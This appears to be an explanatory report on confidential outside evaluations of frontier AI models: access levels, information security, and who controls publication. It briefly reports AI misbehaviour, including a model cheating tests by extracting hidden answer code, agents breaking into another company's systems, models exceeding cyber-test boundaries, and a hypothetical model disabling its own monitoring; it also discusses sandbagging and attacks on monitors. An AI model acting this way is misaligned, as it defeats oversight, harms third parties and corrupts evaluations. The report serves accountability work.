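# Private and Public Evaluations of AI Models: How Confidential Outside Testing Works and What Publication Changes

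## What is kept private in a model evaluation, and from whom

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test in which people give the model questions or tasks, record what it does and judge the results. Some evaluations measure capability, such as skill at hacking or biology. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying or going beyond an assigned task, and some examine the safety practices of the developer, the company that builds the model. The developer runs many of these evaluations itself. It may also bring in outside (or third-party) evaluators, people or organisations separate from the developer who test the model or review the developer's evidence about it. Outside evaluators often work under agreements that limit what they may tell anyone else.

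Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, went through a fairly typical version of this. Before the release, Anthropic gave access for 10 business days to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR set the model five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, as METR (2026) explains in a note on its independence. The text went into the system card, the long document that a developer publishes about a new model.

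Most readers will read only the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the outside work on this question in one sentence. It states that external testing produced findings "consistent with" Anthropic's own conclusion that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers. That sentence is accurate, but it omits METR's statement that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

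Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a narrow purpose) and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A harness is the software that presents the tasks, gives the model tools and memory, and records its answers. A score therefore reflects the model, the harness and the amount of effort put into elicitation. To study the effect of that effort, METR (2024) built a series of agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and ran them on moderately easy tasks. METR worried that a developer's later improvements, or an outsider with stolen model weights, could unlock abilities that the original test had missed.

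### Five things that can be public or private

"Private evaluation" can refer to secrecy about the model, the test content, the test design, the results or the terms of the engagement. Each of these may be disclosed to some of the relevant parties (the developer, the evaluator, governments, customers and the public) and withheld from others.

The developer always has the model, but evaluators' access varies a good deal. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the model's unedited reasoning text. OpenAI provided all of these through an API, a remote connection that leaves the model on the developer's own servers. Customers sometimes get access before the public too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) includes results from early testers, one of whom had used the model to move 680,000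 lines of code. Other evaluations use models that are already public. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models through the ordinary developer interfaces, although Anthropic noted that each company relaxed some of its safety filters for the other.

Test content means the questions or tasks, the answers and the scoring rules. Evaluators often keep this material from the developer, because a model that has trained on the questions can score well without being more able. Governments may see content that nobody else does. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators share dangerous datasets only with vetted recipients who need them. The paper is part of a series by an international network of government evaluators. Plenty of test content is not secret, however. One of METR's tasks for Claude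 Opus 5.5 was a constrained version of a popular public competition in AI research.

Scoring rules are easy to overlook, but they can greatly change a result. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was around 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and anyone who saw only one of them without its scoring rule would have badly misread the model.

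Test design is what the evaluator intends to measure, plus the evidence that the test measures it. The design can be public even when the test's content is private. For tests about biological weapons, for example, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests that evaluators describe how they built and validated the dataset and perhaps publish some synthetic examples. Customers and the public could then judge whether the test resembles the real danger without seeing a usable question. But if the design is fully public, developers can tune their models to the methods, just as they can to known questions.

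Evaluation results can be shared in different levels of detail, from complete transcripts of a model's behaviour to a single sentence. The developer may need every detail to fix a weakness, and a government body may get a fuller version than the public does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose full reports for company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. The public version of METR's report on GPT-5 omitted some material. Answering a reader's question, Lucas Sato listed the redactions as details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025. He added that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, but outsiders cannot check this directly.

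The terms of the engagement cover who pays, how long the test lasts, what access the evaluator has and who can change the report. The developer and the evaluator know these terms, but Brundage and colleagues found that the contracts are usually bespoke and that the public rarely sees them. When evaluators disclose the terms, this can change how readers interpret the findings. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

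The table lists four arrangements that someone might reasonably call a private evaluation. Each cell shows who can see the item, or how public it is.

| Arrangement | Model | Test content | Test design | Results | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, METR, early customers | METR; some tasks have public sources | Public in outline | Public as a summary that Anthropic could edit | Public in part |
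| Secret test, published scores | Anyone, once released | Evaluator only | Public | Public | Public or private |
| Public test, withheld results | Developer, perhaps an evaluator | Public | Public | Developer, perhaps an evaluator or government | Usually private |
| Developer's internal tests with outside review | Developer, perhaps the reviewer | Developer | Developer, partly the reviewer | Developer, partly the reviewer; summary for the public | Public in part |

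The bottom row resembles METR's review of Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The report relied heavily on Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of its staff, but gave the public only summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the underlying evidence through other work with the company. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

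### A secret test and a secret score

In the second row's case, an evaluator might write 100 questions, show them to nobody, and announce that a model on public sale answered 83% of them correctly. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada uses this score as an illustration, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for how the model would do on similar questions. Customers and governments can make some use of the score if they also have the interval and a decent description of the test design. But neither they nor the developer can check for bad questions or wrong answers in the key, so everyone has to trust the quality of the evaluator's work for as long as the test stays in use.

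In the reverse case, the test is a public benchmark that anyone can download, but the developer runs it on an unreleased model and keeps the score to itself or shares it with an evaluator in confidence. The GPT-5.6 Sol report contains something close to this. METR found its own time-horizon figures unreliable, so it relied on "other benchmark scores shared with us by OpenAI" and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR's post neither gives the scores nor names the benchmarks, so readers can't tell whether the tests were public.

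This second kind of secrecy may be temporary. If the test is public and the developer later releases the same model, outsiders can run the test themselves and learn the score, provided they can match the harness and the elicitation. But by then the developer has already decided to release the model.

### The reasons on each side

Developers and evaluators offer four reasons for confidentiality:

- Uncontaminated tests: questions that stay with the evaluator are much less likely to end up in a model's training data.
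- Hazardous findings: detailed answers about weapons, or a record of how testers got past a model's safeguards, could help people who want to do harm.
- Trade secrets: some evidence about risk, such as the compute and training information mentioned in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is also commercially sensitive.
- Candour: developers can share more technical detail with an evaluator, as METR points out, if they know that it will go no further.

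Those who want more publication have three:

- Verification: other researchers can repeat a test or find its flaws only if they know what the evaluator did.
- Comparison: customers and governments need results with known methods and settings in order to choose between systems.
- Accountability: the public has little reason to accept a company's word about the safety of its own products without evidence that outsiders can examine.

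### From the 2023 pilots to embedded evaluation

The practice is recent. In March 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published an account of its tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Beth Barnes of ARC described a search for one dangerous capability, the ability to autonomously gain resources and evade human oversight. ARC worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also did not have the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI eventually released. ARC's evaluation team became a separate organisation, METR, in December 2023.

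By 2025 METR was publishing substantial reports of its own on OpenAI's models, still under non-disclosure agreements. Its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol carry the same notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR's subject matter was also widening, with its list of updates including an October 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report on its own models and a March 2026 account of how a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weak points.

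In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Under pressure after this and other incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the company with access to internal systems, documents or employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that by mid-October six METR employees had equipment, office space and broad internal access at Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots involving four organisations. Some researchers thought these fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;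 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilots' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

METR is the evaluator that appears most often in this history. It focuses on what models can do autonomously and on the risk of people losing control of them. It takes no payment from AI companies except free use of their models, but it has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. Its pilot at OpenAI puts six people inside the company for four months, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of that work an essential part of the deal. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has a six-week pilot at OpenAI to examine how well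 the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. SecureBio covers biological risks, and in the autumn of 2026 it was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Governments also have evaluators. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research took part in testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* from the Greek outlet LiFO. The United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation has produced a template for evaluation reports. Canada, France, Singapore and the European Union's AI Office contribute to the international network behind the Canadian guidance. That guidance advises evaluators to be as transparent as they can by default and to withhold only what could enable misuse, compromise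 safety or spoil a test.

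## How a confidential evaluation is carried out

Most engagements between a developer and an outside evaluator follow roughly the same steps. The two sides agree on a scope and sign a contract. The developer provides a model and answers questions about it. The evaluator runs its tests, checks the results and sends the developer a private report. The developer responds, and sometimes a public report follows.

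METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of four such engagements, run in parallel. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR called the exercise a pilot and has been fairly candid about how it worked, including the parts that favoured the companies.

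### Scope and contract

The work the two sides agree on depends on what the developer wants from an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that develop advanced AI models, lists three purposes. An outsider may confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its safety conclusions follow from the evidence. An outsider may also test how robust those conclusions are by using different methods or attacking the model's safeguards. Finally, an outsider may supplement the developer's staff with expertise the staff lack, for instance in biosecurity, though this isn't really a check on the developer.

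The purpose of the evaluation affects what the evaluator needs. Someone repeating a test needs a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum admits that these conditions are often hard to achieve. An evaluator with its own tests sometimes needs only a representative version of the model and the existing documentation. The Forum generally holds that outsiders should get the minimum information necessary.

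Evaluators tend to want more than access to the standard model. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, asked for a version of the model that refuses nothing, the ability to fine-tune the model and switch its safeguards on and off, and regular technical discussions with the people who know it best.

The contract then sets out what the evaluator must keep confidential. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of the company's agreements with outside assessors. They define confidential information to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models output, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator who signs these terms needs OpenAI's permission to publish transcripts from an unreleased model or to describe the contract. OpenAI offers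 all its assessors money or free use of its models, and says that neither depends on the results.

For the Frontier Risk Report, the law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements. METR would write a private report for each company and one public report covering all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report.

The main danger at this stage is too narrow a scope, because nobody can later report on a question the evaluator was not allowed to ask. For example, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of an open-weight model, OpenAI's guidelines excluded any recommendation that the company could not carry out within 14 business days.

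### Three kinds of model access

With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts to the model and read its responses, but can't inspect its internals. The access may still include the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without refusal training, or several checkpoints (versions the developer saved at different points in training).

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or some control over them. The evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on its own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all of the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) and gradients (the signals used to adjust the model in training). It can also retrain the model towards an objective the evaluator chooses.

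*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels that combine these kinds of access with the information and time an evaluator gets. Each level includes everything in the one before it. The paper offers the levels partly as an interpretation of the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

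| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What an evaluator can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, raw chain of thought, versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from the training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance; obvious vulnerabilities |
| AL2 | Grey-box: word probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, responses of the safety filters | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | Better estimates of the most the model can do; targeted tests of safeguards |
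| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment, including hidden abilities that prompting misses |

To estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer that it nearly always withholds, an evaluator with black-box access has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. If the evaluator can see the model's output probabilities, it can get a more precise estimate from fewer runs. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator test whether a model could do a task it refuses or fails if it had a little extra training. White-box access lets the evaluator look for internal signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) that may never show up in the model's answers.

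However, the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying them on a closed model, though they could check only public information. Deeper access also reveals more about a model. For example, an evaluator could use word probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture. Developers can limit this risk by offering access only through an API, and secure hardware may eventually help too.

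The levels are useful shorthand, but people already use them differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted all three in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in a project that Google supported. They put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1.

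METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and SecureBio's four with Astra would both be too short for AL1, whatever else the evaluators received. Stating the model access, the information and the number of days separately is probably more informative than quoting a level.

In the Frontier Risk Report exercise, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. This is still black-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions. The exercise stood out more for the choice of models and the amount of company information METR received than for the level of access.

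### Whether the tested model is the released one

A developer often keeps changing a model until shortly before release, so the evaluator may test a version that customers never use. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a version of that checkpoint that does not refuse requests. SecureBio therefore seems to have relied on OpenAI's word to link its scores to the released product.

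A longer testing window doesn't solve this and may make it worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly over 20 business days, so an evaluator who starts early enough to be thorough risks testing the wrong version. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models that are available sooner and similar enough to the final one, but it regarded how similar they must be as an open question.

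The safeguards around a model can also differ. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for SecureBio's pre-release test, which made sense for measuring what the model could do. On one task, the version without refusals reliably found a way past a commercial system for screening DNA orders, while the launch candidate refused to try. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers on that test. Readers need both the capability and safeguard results to judge how dangerous the product is.

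### Questions that testing can't answer

Some facts are available only from the developer, and Charnock and colleagues group these into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. For the Frontier Risk Report, the companies gave METR non-public information about their models' capabilities, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their work was progressing. METR collected at least some of this through a questionnaire, which it has since reused. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it updated answers to the key claims and told it about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved.

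The evaluator usually has little means of checking such answers. One partial remedy is a company attestation, a formal statement by the developer that a fact it gave the evaluator is true. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. This is useful to METR and requires OpenAI to reveal very little. But the attestation's reliability depends on the records and honesty of the people who make it.

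The records may also be incomplete. In August 2026 METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examines how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. METR reports that two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. The data they first received had limitations, and OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data and run further experiments. An evaluator with a fixed testing period before a launch might not have been able to return.

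More information doesn't always help either. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators are unlikely to have time to use extra documents when the testing window is short.

### How METR protects what it learns

By now the evaluator holds information that a competitor or a criminal might pay for. In February 2026, METR described how it protects such information. It uses six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and prefixes documents and chat channels with the level so that staff don't have to rely on memory. Information about an unreleased model, including the name of its developer, goes only to the researchers directly involved.

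METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people know which model it refers to, and they call the company the "playful-panda lab". METR also makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation. Only the people on that evaluation can open the copy, or generate or read the model's outputs. UK AISI has used a similar system, with one codename for each main company and another for each pre-release test.

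Some of the leaks METR worries about are mundane. The name of a calendar event can appear on the display outside a meeting room. If staff confirm that METR doesn't have access to one model, people can draw conclusions when staff decline to answer about another. Betting on a public prediction market could also give information away. New staff practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

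The rules also restrict what staff can say about AI companies in general. Staff may discuss specific points that public information supports, but should avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company's model is close to being able to do a given task. The drawback is that the people who have seen the most models are less free than most to compare them.

Two security incidents followed within three months. METR (2026) reports that in March a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the researcher's app silently disabled the login check and left the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, the credential for using a developer's models, and over three weeks used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations use the companies'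 models so heavily that high traffic and strange errors seem normal.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database to queries through its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had ended up in it. An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the flaw or read anything non-public.

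METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. In March its internal barriers seem to have worked, because the stolen key gave access only to public models. The May incident is more worrying, even though nobody appears to have exploited it, because barriers between sensitive and ordinary data don't help when someone has put sensitive data with the ordinary data. This is METR's own account, and several AI companies saw it before publication, but an outside security firm, Calif, validated the findings about the stolen key.

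Hurel and colleagues list credential compromise and accidental exposure among seven kinds of security risk that come with outside access. METR has now experienced both. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, but it is still reasonable for a developer to hesitate to give an evaluator more than it needs.

### Running and checking the tests

Because the testing window is short, testers have to do much of the work before the model arrives. UK AISI prepares a "preregistration" that sets out the tasks, baselines, scoring rules and form of the headline claims. Its research directors and outside advisers comment on this plan while it can still be changed. Testers can't finalize the prompts and settings until they can try the model.

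UK AISI also described three tiers of testing, with a worrying or surprising result in one leading to the next:

- Light: automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.
- Standard: one to two weeks of testing, with manual elicitation and some work by human experts.
- Elevated: several weeks of extensive expert testing, possibly including studies of how much the model helps people with a task.

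The institute called these tiers an ideal it was still working towards. If the estimates are about right, SecureBio's four days with Astra were barely enough for the light tier, and METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5 would have covered standard testing but left little time for checking and writing. Charnock and colleagues similarly conclude that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually can't design new tests or rerun those that failed.

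Some quality checks concern the scoring. UK AISI uses language models to grade open-ended answers against expert-written rubrics, and calibrates their grades against those of human experts. It also uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, because testers who adjusted their prompts to fit the scored tasks would overestimate the model's capabilities.

During testing, the evaluator's prompts pass through the developer's servers. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that developers won't log them, and OpenAI says it offers zero data retention where an assessor needs it. Keeping no data on the developer's side protects the test questions, but the evaluator's own logs may then be the only full record if the two sides later disagree about what happened.

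In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside partners had found incidents in recent cyber evaluations in which its models' activity went beyond the intended testing boundaries. Evaluators often ask for weaker safeguards to measure what a model can really do, which makes the security of their own test environment more important.

### From private reports to a public one

At the end of the Frontier Risk Report exercise, METR prepared a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy, without asking for their permission. It made minor edits in response, to correct or add information.

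No company could veto the public report, but METR let participants withdraw silently before they had approved any of their non-public information for publication. METR describes the approvals as coming after the private reports, so a company could presumably have read METR's assessment of it, disliked it and withdrawn without the public learning that it had taken part. Withdrawing would have kept the company's own problems out of the report almost as effectively as a veto, though it would not have suppressed what METR wrote about its rivals.

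The companies could also redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR marked a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions. METR says that a number of interesting details supporting its key claims were still removed without any note, so the statement does not mean that the rest of the text is complete.

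METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the result. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships, which suggests that it might have been more willing to keep an equally weak claim in a company's favour.

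METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

The timing also differed from that of a normal pre-release test. The exercise assessed companies rather than a particular model, and METR intends to repeat it periodically. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is much more promising for assessing the risk from misaligned AI than testing one model at release. This approach also removes the pressure of a launch date, but the findings may be out of date by the time anyone reads them. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its work, gives the publication date as 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed.

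### Reviewing the developer's evidence instead of testing the model

Sometimes the outsider runs no tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a model whose weights anyone can download. Before releasing it, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could fine-tune it to reach the "High" level for biological and chemical or cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI had found that the default model did not reach its indicative thresholds for that level.

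OpenAI did the adversarial fine-tuning itself and asked METR and other outsiders to review the methods and results. It explained that experiments on this scale need infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI companies have. This seems reasonable, but it meant that all the experimental evidence came from the model's developer. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

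The reviewers first received an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts from tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model given the same kind of fine-tuning. They then met OpenAI's researchers to ask questions. METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent.

Several of these concerned ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols. This test was especially important because an earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. METR, which reviewed the evidence without access to the model, asked for further checks, and it emerged that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. In response, OpenAI improved the evidence by rerunning all the models on a corrected version and adding fine-tuning data closer to the test, in the form of protocols with deliberate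 errors.

A review like this has limits that a full test does not. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewing a methodology can't reveal errors that appear only when someone runs the test, and that documents describe how a safety system should work rather than how it actually works. But a reviewer may see evidence that no outsider could produce, and may be able to judge what the public is missing. For example, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

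OpenAI's model card lists nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table shows eight, probably because METR considered one of the urgent recommendations, a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied to this request that it uses a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biological and chemical capability in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasoning for them or the registration procedure. METR could therefore examine how OpenAI measured the model, but did not know what score would have counted as High.

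METR's published account originally mentioned differences between the draft and final versions of OpenAI's paper. METR removed the reference at OpenAI's request, because OpenAI considers the content of its drafts confidential.

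## Who decides what the evaluator may publish

METR deleted one reference at OpenAI's request, a minor change. The terms developers and evaluators agree on can allow much larger removals, even of the whole report.

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring in 3% of test runs, and that this began after the developer changed how it trained the model. What the public learns depends on which of five kinds of publication terms the evaluator signed.

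### From no publication to free publication

If the contract allows no publication, the developer can keep the whole finding private, and readers may never learn that anyone ran the test. The 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude worked this way, and METR later cautioned in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should treat those models as audited. The developer can still describe the testing. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI said it reported outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". But OpenAI decides what is relevant, so a reader of the card might learn that outsiders had tested the model without learning about the 3%.

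An approval right lets the developer block all or part of the evaluator's report for any reason. The developer might remove the 3% figure or change it to "a small number of runs". METR warns readers about this in its reports on OpenAI's models, with a notice that OpenAI's staff had to approve the text. The notice is useful, but readers can't tell from it how much OpenAI cut, if anything, and they would never see it on a report that OpenAI had blocked entirely. An evaluator who expects an objection may also leave a claim out of the draft.

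A redaction right is narrower, because the developer can remove only stated kinds of confidential information. The 3% should stay in the report, but the change in training probably won't. How much narrower depends on what counts as confidential. The OpenAI agreements described in the previous section cover everything an unreleased model outputs, as well as the evaluator's own work product. With a definition that broad, a redaction right is close to an approval right. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Readers may not know about the removals unless the evaluator marks them or describes them in a statement.

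With comment-only terms, the developer reads a draft and can object, but the evaluator decides. The developer can't stop the finding, though it may persuade the evaluator to give it less prominence. Readers find out about such changes only if the evaluator mentions them. METR and Redwood Research did so after the Hugging Face investigation, when they said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. (Their terms weren't comment-only, since OpenAI also redacted non-public information.)

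Free publication means the evaluator does not have to show the developer anything first. This is most realistic when the evaluator needs nothing from the developer. For example, METR has tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model has no contractual way to stop an evaluator from publishing an unfavourable result. But the evaluator would be unlikely to discover that a change in training had caused a particular behaviour, because that information is inside the company.

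Developers also have influence over publication that isn't written into any contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but know "that it comes at a cost". An evaluator that is free to publish a damaging report may still wonder whether the developer will let it test the next model.

### The trade-secret argument

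Developers have a serious reason to want some control. Someone embedded in an AI company may see training code, datasets, failed experiments and plans for future models. Much of this would be valuable to a competitor, and a lot of it is know-how that people carry in their heads. Reuters' sources say the companies fear that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

An evaluator can leak one company's secrets to another without being dishonest. METR has staff inside Anthropic and has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run. If a researcher knows that one company tried a method and dropped it, this will probably affect the questions they ask at the next company, and an engineer there may learn something from the questions alone. Publication is riskier in one respect, because a technical detail in a public report reaches every competitor at once and nobody can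 take it back.

A developer that lets evaluators in also risks losing its secrets, a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. If this happens regularly, the developers that allow outside testing may fall behind or stop inviting evaluators, and the public would then know less than it does now. Confidentiality is normal in the technology industry, and these companies have more to lose than most. Reuters describes them as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings.

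The companies have discussed two safeguards that don't involve the text of reports. Their employees could observe embedded teams at work, or evaluators embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. OpenAI has protocols on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods for its embedded assessors. Evaluators have safeguards too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes access controls that protect well against theft but can't do much about what evaluators remember.

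Both safeguards have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about a safety problem while a colleague watches. Barring evaluators from working for two companies at once would strain a field that has few qualified people. It would also make it harder to notice a weakness that two companies share, because the people best placed to notice it would not see both.

The trade-secret argument is much stronger for withholding particular facts than for withholding conclusions. A competitor would gain little from reading that a model switched off its monitoring in 3% of runs, but might gain a lot from the details of the training change. This supports a right to redact material on a short list of protected subjects, and perhaps some rules about where evaluators can work next, but it doesn't seem to justify a right to approve the whole text. Outsiders won't always recognise a secret when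 they write one down, but letting the developer read the draft and request redactions deals with that.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Some facts are both commercially valuable and needed to judge risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

Anthropic ran into the problem in 2025, when it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, partly because they were not dramatically more capable than earlier models. The increase in effective compute was relevant evidence. Effective compute is an estimate of how much computation would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, and a very large increase would make it more plausible that a new model had abilities nobody had noticed. But a competitor who knew this figure and roughly how much hardware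 Anthropic had could estimate how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving.

Training methods raise the same difficulty. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its bad intentions rather than lose them. An evaluator who uses the chain of thought as evidence therefore needs to know about such training. METR asked Anthropic how much of this training it had done. It also asked how the company had checked its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report.

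METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows one way to handle these facts. METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the removals. METR looked at four things:

- Scope: what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much of it.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
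- Balance: whether the removals struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any removal bore on METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The removals were relatively small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that the details were either open to misuse or commercially sensitive, and thought publishing them would have done little for transparency or safety, or even done some harm.

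METR recommended one change, which was that Anthropic summarise the removed information about differences in capability between the models. The final report states that Anthropic had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, but it does not give the estimate. METR thought withholding these facts was appropriate, and identified them as the only removals material to its assessment.

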